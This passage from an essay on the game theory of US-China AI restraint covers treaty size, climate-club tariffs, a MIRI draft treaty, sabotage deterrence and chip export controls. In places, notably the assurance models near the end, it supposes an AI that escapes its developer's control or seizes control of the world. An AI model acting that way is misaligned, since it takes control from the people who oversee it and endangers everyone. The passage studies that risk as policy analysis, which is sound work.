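where *x* − *y* is the difference between the two deals, *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each of them loses per year without an agreement. In one of Fearon's examples, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. The expected delay is then one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at only 2 percent, the delay rises to five years. If they discount at 10 percent but lose 10 a year instead of 5, it falls to six months.

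An AI agreement would involve hard bargaining of this kind. A limit on frontier development might preserve whatever lead the United States has at the time, so the United States would want it early and China might want to catch up first. The 1946 dispute over who had to give up what first was also partly about terms. But a government that believes the race is becoming more dangerous every month should settle sooner. The prediction is weaker when many compromises are possible. Fearon notes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay in that case.

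Fearon also expects that governments won't negotiate seriously about agreements they think they couldn't enforce. Instead, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The US-China dialogue has so far consisted of exchanging views, which fits this prediction, though a serious negotiation might also begin that way.

### Why treaties stay small

In a group of ten states, nine cannot race against only the tenth. If they race to punish it, they also lose the safety they gave one another by holding back. Barrett's model shows how much this matters. States first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together whether to hold back, and do so only if it leaves them better off than a general race. Outsiders decide for themselves, and they race.

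In the earlier example with ten states, restraint by one state takes 3 from that state and gives 1 to each of the ten. With *k* members, each member gets *k* − 3, so a treaty benefits its members only if it has at least four. With exactly four, each member gets 1 and each of the six outsiders gets 4. No member leaves, because the remaining three would gain nothing from restraint and would go back to racing, which would leave everyone with 0. No outsider joins either, because a fifth member would get 2 instead of 4. The treaty stops at four members, although each of the ten states would get 7 if they all held back.

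If the benefit of restraint is larger, the treaty gets smaller.

| Benefit to each state when one state holds back | Payoff to each state if all ten hold back | Members in a stable treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 |

When the benefit is 2, two members on their own get 1 each, so they carry on even if everyone else leaves. A third state can therefore get 4 by staying out, compared with 3 by joining. When the benefit is only 0.31, the treaty is barely worth having even with all ten states, so any one state's departure would end it, but the states would lose very little if that happened. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full global cooperation only when the total gains are small.

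Barrett obtains this result even when he assumes that states always keep the treaties they sign. Chayes and Chayes thought compliance rarely needed enforcement, and Downs and his colleagues replied that states avoid demanding treaties. Barrett's result implies that even if Chayes and Chayes were right about compliance, a treaty could still fail because the states that mattered never joined.

The prospects are much better for an agreement between two states, which in Barrett's model can always sustain full cooperation because neither can leave without ending it. The United States and China are close to this position as long as no third country could build frontier AI without them. If several could, each would be tempted to leave the restraint to the others. The states in Barrett's model are also identical, unlike real ones, and the treaty offers them only the public good itself. The result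 changes if the treaty also offers a benefit that members can keep from outsiders.

### The ozone treaty

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nearly every country has joined. Members may trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers.

When few countries are members, an outsider can ignore the trade restrictions because it has plenty of others to trade with, but staying out becomes expensive once most countries have joined, which gives the rest a reason to follow. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), Barrett points out that the restrictions make joining resemble a coordination game, in which a country wants to do what the others are doing, even though protecting the ozone layer is still a prisoner's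 dilemma.

Trade restrictions alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little of the damage. China and India stayed out at first, and joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. Barrett thinks the payments made membership attractive and the threat of trade restrictions fair. They also shifted part of the enforcement problem to ensuring that the rich countries paid.

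Members also threatened to restrict trade with Russia, which was already a party to the agreement, when it indicated that it would not comply. The threat was more implied than open, and according to Barrett it worked.

A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe, because the countries that carry it out lose trade too. Here the members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had stopped making the chemicals but kept buying them from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, which economists call leakage. Restricting trade protected the members from this.

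AI could involve leakage as well. If members limited their own frontier development, investors, engineers and customers might move to countries that had not joined. Members would then have a reason to stop selling advanced chips to those countries and to stop buying AI services from them, even if they had no wish to punish them. That would make a threat to cut off this trade more believable than a threat to impose an arbitrary tariff.

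In other respects ozone was an easier problem than AI. Barrett found the benefits of a ban so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The difficult part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving. The leading AI powers have not concluded that they would gain by stopping alone, so the inducement would have to be much stronger.

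### Tariffs on outsiders

Ozone rules affect a small number of chemicals, whereas almost every product involves some carbon emissions. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty for climate policy, in which members of a "climate club" would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each member would have to keep its domestic carbon price, the amount emitters pay per ton of carbon dioxide, above an agreed minimum.

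Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, each of which joins the club if doing so serves its own economic interest. He modeled 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joins at any of the four prices. Small tariffs lead regions to join when the required carbon price is moderate.

| Required carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result |
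|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Tariffs of 3% or more achieve all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | Tariffs of 3% or more achieve all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | Tariffs of 5% or more achieve nearly all the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff |

Suppose, for example, that the United States is deciding whether to join, the required price is $25, and the other rich countries are already members. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. The difference comes from avoiding a $15.6 billion loss from other members' tariffs and gaining $36.7 billion from the tariffs that members put on countries still outside.

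Demanding too much can weaken the club. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price is lower when the club demands $100 than when it demands $50. Most regions find the higher price too expensive and accept the tariff instead, and with few members left, the tariff hardly hurts non-members. An agreement to stop all frontier AI development would resemble the $100 club more than the $25 one, because it requires a very large sacrifice. A more modest agreement, perhaps on testing and security, might attract the members it needs with a much smaller penalty.

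*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) supports the general idea with a more detailed model of world trade, in which a climate club achieves 33 to 68 percent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. Most of this effect comes from making the penalty depend on membership, since carbon taxes at the border, which charge for the emissions in imported goods without rewarding the exporting country for joining, achieve only 3.4 percent.

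Nordhaus assumes outsiders don't retaliate, which would be risky to assume in a dispute with China or the United States. Each could answer a tariff with its own tariffs or by withholding goods the other needs. Both models also simulate a policy that Nordhaus described as an idealized blueprint. They assume that governments pursue their national economic interest, but a government that regards AI as a matter of survival might accept a tariff far above 10 percent.

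### Punishment without force

Whether a tariff on outsiders withholds a reward or imposes a penalty is debatable, and the same tariff can do both. A country that has never had access to the market misses out on a benefit, while a country that loses existing access is harmed.

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, classify such measures as a form of law enforcement they call outcasting, which means denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership without using physical force. They trace it to medieval Iceland, where private people rather than police enforced the law, and to the medieval church, which excommunicated offenders. The World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union also rely on it. Hathaway and Shapiro use these cases to answer the claim that international law isn't really law because it has no police. They accept for the sake of argument that law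 needs enforcement, but they deny that the enforcer has to use violence or belong to the institution whose rules it enforces.

Outcasting can take several forms, and the Montreal Protocol combines some of the stronger ones. The members decide together whether to suspend a country, and all of them must take part in suspending trade, including those the breach didn't particularly harm. The penalty doesn't have to match the harm done, and it applies to trade because retaliating in kind would damage the ozone layer further. An AI agreement would also need a penalty in a different field from the offense, because a coalition that responded to a dangerous project by starting its own would make everyone less safe. It could instead suspend trade in chips, which wouldn't add to the danger.

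Making participation compulsory helps with the second-order free-rider problem, because a state that keeps trading with the cheat is then breaking a rule itself. The United Nations called for a voluntary arms embargo against South Africa in 1963 and made it mandatory in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro consider mandatory sanctions generally more effective, but such sanctions need wider political agreement. The duty to punish also depends on the members' willingness to punish one another for neglecting it.

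Outcasting fails when there is nothing left to take away. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma under military rule, which was already so isolated that further exclusion meant little. Outcasting works better in larger groups, because an excluded state loses more, and it favors powerful states over weak ones. It also depends on members detecting the violation. For AI, the Burma example suggests that trade and scientific exchange between the United States and China are worth keeping if either wants the option of withdrawing them later. Each restriction the US government places on chip sales to China for other reasons leaves it with less to offer in return for restraint, or to threaten to withhold.

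### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI systems, based on whether their laws and regulators met international standards for overseeing AI. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those countries, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification.

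The organization would publish a decision, and governments would act on it at their own borders. The organization itself would have no power to punish anyone. Trager and colleagues modeled this on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries oversee their airlines. A country that values access to foreign markets has a reason to regulate its own companies, and the organization's inspectors don't have to supervise every laboratory.

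Governments have made only a little progress toward this. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on accepting the Paris Call uses the same inducement, but a government can accept principles without letting anyone check how it regulates its companies.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. Barrett considered it practically impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded product, and tracing the AI behind every product may be no easier, since programmers, designers and factory managers all use AI. A strict ban might cover most of world trade, while a ban limited to AI services and software would be easier to enforce but would exert less pressure. The proposal also applies only to civilian AI, so a government could hold a certificate for its companies and run a military project outside the system.

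### Sharing technology

A leading state could also pay a rival not to race, but this works poorly. If the leader pays a lump sum, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once the rival can no longer catch up. The rival can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

In a 2022 draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager show that sharing technology can succeed where payments fail. The leading state shares some of its discoveries, and the other state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of research, much as non-nuclear states received civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each transfer keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, so the leading state has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that this can work even when neither state can fully observe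 the other's actions.

When being first is very valuable and smaller advances are also worth a lot, the two states avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. A rival that is almost level may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to offer anything. When smaller advances are worth less, a leader can persuade a distant rival not to compete at all. The best time for such an agreement may therefore not last long, and governments would have trouble recognizing it because AI companies keep their newest systems private.

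The same arrangement could cover access to compute or finished models. Members that accepted limits on training could use a shared data center for medicine or scientific research, or run advanced models they had agreed not to build themselves. Smaller countries would have a good reason to join, because most could not build frontier AI anyway and would give up little.

### How large a fine

Members of such a club could still cheat. Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, since the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. That is true if everyone can see what the member does, but a developer that races in secret is better off than an outsider because it keeps the benefits of membership.

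"The AI regulator's dilemma", a simple model published in August 2026, puts numbers on this. Its values are illustrative, and its author disclaims formal training in game theory or computer science. A developer can stay out, join and follow the rules, or join and cheat. Joining adds 0.48 to a developer's payoff, and following the rules subtracts 0.20. A cheat avoids that loss and gains another 0.35 by racing, but loses 0.10 by having to hide the cheating. Regulators punish a cheat 50 percent of the time and mistakenly punish an honest developer 6 percent of the time. The punishment is a fine, *F*, which stands for any loss of that size, including the loss of a license or a market.

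- Staying out yields 0.
- Following the rules yields 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06*F*, or 0.28 − 0.06*F*.
- Cheating yields 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.50*F*, or 0.73 − 0.50*F*.

A fine *F* deters cheating only if 0.44*F* is greater than 0.45, so it must exceed 1.023. Honest developers, who fear being fined by mistake, will join only if 0.06*F* is less than 0.28, so the fine must also stay below 4.667. With a fine of 2, an honest member gets 0.16 and a cheat loses 0.27.

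Better detection is more useful than a heavier fine because it deters cheating without discouraging honest developers from joining. If the probability of catching a cheat falls from 50 to 25 percent, the minimum fine needed to deter cheating rises to 2.37, while the maximum stays the same. Membership also has to be broad. The model assumes that the club includes 60 percent of the world's frontier AI capacity and that its value grows with that share. With a fine of 1.46, honest developers do not gain by joining if the share is below 36 percent. A club without the United States might therefore not be worth joining, even for developers willing to follow its rules.

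The model's most optimistic assumption is that staying out of the club is worth 0. At the smallest fine that deters cheating, an honest member gets about 0.22. If racing openly outside the club is worth more than that, no fine can both deter cheating and keep the developer in. Racing in secret is worth 0.35 before subtracting the cost of hiding, and a developer outside the club doesn't have to hide. Racing openly could therefore easily be worth more than 0.22, although the developer may lose access to chips and customers.

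### Rewards that help a state race

The reward for complying has to be worth more to a country than racing. That is realistic for a country with no chance of reaching the frontier, and for a leading country that is asked to give up only a little. It is much harder to achieve if a government expects AI to bring military superiority or very rapid economic growth, because other countries can offer only benefits from today's economy. Trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year may look small next to that prospect, even if the government thinks it has only a modest chance of coming true.

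Another drawback of compute as a reward is that states also need it to race. In the first example of reciprocity, suppose that members receive chips that raise the value of a year of mutual restraint from 3 to 4. If the same chips raise the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 7, the required weight on the future is (7 − 4)/(7 − 1), which is still 0.5, so the reward has not made restraint easier to sustain. If they raise the payoff from racing alone to 8, the required weight rises to 0.57, and the reward has made cheating more attractive. Critics of the nuclear bargain had a similar worry, that civilian assistance had spread weapons technology.

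Lending compute is safer than giving it away. If several members jointly run the data center that holds the chips, they can watch for large training runs and cut off a state that breaks the rules. Providing access to a finished model is safer still, though a state could use the model's answers to help train its own model. Market access, medicines and energy would only indirectly help a state race.

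But these safer rewards weaken the mechanism that Stafford and Trager rely on. A state that depends on someone else's data center, and has let its own research decline, can no longer threaten to resume the race if the leader cuts it off. It would have to trust the leader to keep sharing even when the leader no longer needed its restraint. China would therefore have good reason to refuse such an offer from the United States, which would itself have good reason not to hand over anything China could keep.

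## The case for enforcement by the strongest states

A club's benefits won't restrain a state that expects to gain more by racing. The United States and China might still be able to stop it. On this view, a few states are already strong enough to compel the rest, so restraint doesn't need an authority above every state.

In the ten-state example, if only two states hold back, each gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from a general race. But if those two can threaten each of the other eight with a penalty above 2, all ten hold back and each gets 7. Monitoring and threats could reduce each enforcer's payoff by almost 7 and still leave it better off than in a race. If neither enforcer can coerce the others alone, neither can leave the work to its partner, because enforcement would fail.

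The treaty in Barrett's model stopped at four members because outsiders could race without consequences. Coercion by the two strongest states would remove that option. The agreement would then depend mainly on those two states, and a two-party agreement is always sustainable in Barrett's model.

### A treaty run by two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with today's methods as a threat to human survival, has published a plan of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with a commentary on each article. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple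 of years if both countries paused. They think a halt might have to last for decades, so it would have to cover everyone.

The treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the limit is lower than what some developers had already used by 2025.
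- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², developers need no approval.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to gather these chips. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored group could train small models but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

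These thresholds would not stay safe for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could achieve what once took 10²⁴. The treaty therefore also restricts the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

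### Rewards and penalties for everyone else

Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. In a post on states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes shared computing clusters that members could use for socially beneficial purposes, and technical help for poorer countries. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for AI hardware.

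So far this is a club like those in the previous section, with a larger penalty for staying out. Unlike those clubs, it would also let members take what the draft calls protective actions against a state that accepts the penalty and carries on. These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

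The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects an outsider's position to weaken over time, because its chips would break or become obsolete and it could not replace them. But the team acknowledges that, in the meantime, members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that they could stop an outsider's project.

### Who decides

The draft creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General whom the Council appoints.

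| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Change the limit on training | The Director-General for 30 days if the matter is urgent, then the Council |
| Inspect a suspected site | Any member can ask, but the United States and China must both agree |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | The Council, by consensus |
| Impose sanctions | The Council can call for them, and governments apply them |
| Attack a project | Any member, on its own judgment |
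| Review the attack | The Council, afterwards |
| Withdraw | The departing state, with 12 months' notice |

Inspecting a data center requires the host government's consent, but another state can bomb it without anyone's agreement. Scher and colleagues defend allowing such unilateral action, arguing that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They propose short deadlines to make it easier for states to wait before acting. A state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

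Under the draft, an attacker must have credible evidence, limit harm to civilians, and publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat an attack that meets these conditions as aggression, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise and might well retaliate.

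### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that, even without a treaty, states can already threaten to disable one another's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state's rivals have reason to disable its project before it succeeds if the AI would let that state dominate them, or if they fear the state will lose control of it. A state that understands this may decide not to start such a project.

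The threatened actions escalate in stages. A rival might begin with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and then to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

Reciprocity could not deter a state with a better than even chance of winning outright. Sabotage addresses this weakness because it happens before the win and makes it less likely. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning if nobody interferes, and its rival can stop the project three times out of four. The chance of winning falls to 15 percent, and the weight the state must put on the future to be deterred falls to 0.59, which a fairly patient government could meet.

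The threat works only if the rival learns of the project in time and the state behind the project knows that the rival is willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this readiness "must be common knowledge". Covert sabotage fits poorly with that requirement. If a training run fails and its owner blames a software bug, the attack delays the project, but the owner does not learn that the rival is willing to attack. A government might also blame an ordinary failure on a rival.

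A state could try to escape the threat by burying its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals could attack before it was finished. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

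### An unclear line

Each side also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's project succeeded, and 20 if it attacked the project, including the risk of war. If the attack is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the state thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of success. A project might stay below that level for years and then pass it quickly, and neither government would know exactly when the other's estimate had changed.

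A state's threat to attack is easier to believe when it would lose less by attacking, but the state is then also more likely to attack a rival that has no plan to dominate anyone. If a state would lose only 5 percent as much by launching a cyberattack as by being dominated, it gains by attacking whenever it puts the chance that its rival plans to dominate it above 5 percent. A rival with no such plan would have to convince the state that the chance was lower, which could be very hard if the rival was also running the world's largest data centers for ordinary customers.

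Hendrycks and colleagues count defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", open-ended problems that need continual adjustment. Their main answer is transparency. The threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and AI systems might eventually carry these out, reporting only whether a facility is building a dangerous model. This would protect trade secrets and spare data centers that merely run consumer services.

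Without a clear line, the theory is also hard to test. Developers have continued to build more powerful systems since 2025. That could mean the threat doesn't deter anyone, or that nobody has yet gone far enough to provoke an attack.

The MIRI draft would help here because inspectors can check whether a training run exceeded its limit of 10²⁴ operations more easily than they can judge whether a government intends to dominate the world. A state would then have a much better idea of what it had to do to avoid an attack, namely stay below the limit and accept inspectors.

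### The danger of escalation

An attack on a data center could start a war between nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. MAIM relies on the same incentive to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still allow that carefully designed deterrence could be one alternative to racing.

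Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and developing better cyberattacks so that governments have less need for missiles. These measures would probably reduce the danger, but a government that had just lost its most important data center would still have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the attack was over.

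*Superintelligence Strategy* also presents MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave, not as a call to attack anyone. That is a fair answer to the charge that the paper invented the danger, since governments could think of sabotage on their own. It is a less convincing defense of the whole strategy, because the paper also advises states to expand their means of sabotage.

### Export controls on chips

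The United States already uses its position in the chip supply chain against China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies may export. It has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The controls deny China the best American chips but not all useful ones. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to let companies export Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to China. They normally refuse licenses for more powerful chips. A company's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before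 export. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that, under a 2023 rule, companies headquartered in China need a license even for their operations in other countries.

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls, some of them legal. They could rent computing power from data centers abroad, because the rules covered shipments of chips and not access over the internet. Investigators also suspect smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). US officials began investigating the company in 2024 (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

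A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the rental route. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out to about 760 H100s, whereas the MIRI draft would require monitoring from 16 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers above the rule's threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

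It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month gap about three years after the controls began, so China had stayed close. But nobody knows how small the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought any chip they wanted, and smuggling, rentals and licensed sales make the comparison harder.

The United States has less to withhold as China replaces foreign AI hardware with its own, and the evidence on that substitution is also mixed. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes China's progress in replicating the foreign supply chain as slow because the hardware is complex.

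The controls have a more basic limitation as a model for enforcing restraint, because they are meant to keep China behind regardless of what it does. BIS says their purpose is to maintain American technological superiority, and the January rule doesn't offer China better chips if it slows its AI development. The United States could use the same controls to enforce an agreement, but it would have to be willing to relax them when China complied, giving up some of the lead they were meant to protect.

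The controls also change with American politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it withdrew most of it in November 2026. It had loosened the rules for China in January 2026, and it tightened the rules on remote access the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. A state that wanted to avoid punishment might reasonably hope to outlast such an enforcer, or to bargain with it over something else.

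### What holds the two powers

The greatest weakness of this position is that it explains how the United States and China could control other states but not what would make the two keep their own bargain. The Executive Council acts only when both agree. If Chinese intelligence discovered a secret training run in the United States, China could ask for an inspection, but the United States could veto both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch wanted to remove this kind of veto in 1946, but the MIRI draft gives it to the two states whose cheating would matter most.

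The draft partly makes up for this by letting each government monitor the other independently. The technical body must share everything it learns with both. After that, each government would have to rely on its own ability to punish the other, so in a serious dispute the treaty would depend on deterrence by sabotage.

The threat of attack is much less reliable against a great power. Suppose again that a rival's success would do the enforcer 100 units of harm. If attacking a small country would do the enforcer 5 units of harm, it will attack when it puts the rival's chance of success above 5 percent. If attacking a nuclear power would do it 60 units of harm, because of the danger of retaliation, it will attack only when that chance is above 60 percent. Both governments therefore know that a great power can do things that would get a weaker country attacked.

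The rules on withdrawal have the same problem. A departing state must use its 12-month notice period to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or destroy them under supervision. Afterwards it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. If the United States refused to give up its chips, only China would have much chance of forcing it to. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, and give North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

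Their commentary suggests stronger measures. The two governments could install kill switches in each other's data centers, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. They could also require regular approval from several states for chips to keep working, or place important data centers in third countries that could seize them if a government left the agreement.

Kill switches are probably the best of these ideas. They would let each government punish the other quickly and easily without missiles, and neither would use them lightly because the other could respond in kind. But a secret data center would have no switch. Each government would also have to accept that the other could cripple much of its economy during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. Two governments that trusted each other enough to accept that risk might have little need for the switches.

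The United States and China could also break the spirit of the treaty together. The Council can amend it by consensus of its own members, and the technical body can exempt training it considers safe. If both governments decided to share control of more powerful AI, no other state could stop them.

Coercing third countries is more useful for protecting an agreement between the United States and China than for creating one. A government that wants to slow down may worry that a third country will overtake it, and the power to stop that country addresses that worry. But this power gives a government that would rather win the race no reason to slow down. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

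### States without a vote

The best defense of coercing the other eight states in the example is that it leaves them better off than they would be in a general race. But the example gives every state the same costs and benefits. In a real halt, the United States and China would keep most of the computing power and write the rules, while other countries would lose any chance of catching up.

Ordinary members of the MIRI treaty would have little say in return. They could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and the Council's own amendments would take effect without ordinary members' consent. A member that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would probably not sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections, as it does for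 nuclear materials.

The legal case for attacking states that never joined is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a dangerous AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Supporters could answer that self-defense would be impossible once a superintelligence had attacked.

Monitoring would also be expensive for smaller countries relative to their economies, and many have little intelligence infrastructure of their own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks this could make them hesitate to join. It expects the founding powers to do most of the work at first and richer members to share the cost later. Under the draft, Council members would fund the regular budget.

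American chip controls already impose burdens of this kind. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so a Malaysian company may need a license for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. By contrast, in July BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips under an AI cooperation agreement. A country's access to chips currently depends a great deal on its relations with Washington.

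Resentment of such treatment could weaken enforcement. The United States and China would need help from customs officers in Singapore and data center inspectors in Malaysia to find diverted chips, and a government that had no part in making the rules has less reason to look hard. Adding countries to the Council would give them a stake, but the draft requires consensus, so each new member would have a veto. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can act quickly.

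## The case that rivals need assurance more than punishment

Neither the United States nor China can safely coerce the other, but on another view they may not need to. If racing is likely enough to end in disaster for everyone, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that is holding back. It races only because it fears that the rival will race. Such a state needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the rival will keep its word.

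Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued along these lines for several years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) contrasts two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world. One is to build a safer machine first, and the other is to stop anyone from building one, which Grace thought deserved at least some consideration. In Time the following year, she wrote that although someone can win an ordinary arms race, the AI itself may win an AI race. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person wants to sprint because another might, but a sprint could drop everyone into the water.

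Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, addresses the objection that developers are plainly racing. She accepts that they are going fast but denies that speed clearly serves even their selfish interests. She imagines rival cities each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents.

### When cheating stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, turns this idea into a model with two states. If the state that wins the race keeps control of its AI, it gets *W* and the other state gets −*W*. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI and both states get −*D*. If neither state races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and loss of *W* cancel out on average.

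- A state that races against a restrained rival gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.
- If both race, each gets −*qD*.
- A state that holds back while its rival races gets −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which is the same as

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. These are the payoffs on either side of that threshold when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

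| What the state and its rival do | Payoff if *q* is 5% | Payoff if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races, the rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| The state holds back, the rival races | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt. The state would lose 10 by racing alone, so it would not want to cheat on a restrained rival even if nobody could detect or punish the cheating. It would still race against a racing rival, because racing would give it −18 and restraint would give it −26.

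The harm from losing does not affect the threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't racing. American fear of Chinese domination is a reason to race if China is racing but, in this model, not if China has stopped and the United States can be sure of it.

### How much trust a state needs

Even above the threshold, a state that is unsure of its rival may race. Let *t* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Racing improves the state's position by (1 − *q*)*W* whatever the rival does, either from no race to a win or from a certain loss to an even chance. Holding back saves it *qD*, but only if the rival holds back too. Restraint is therefore the better choice when

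*t* ≥ (1 − *q*)*W* / (*qD*)

With *D* still nine times *W*, the formula gives these results.

| Probability of catastrophe | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

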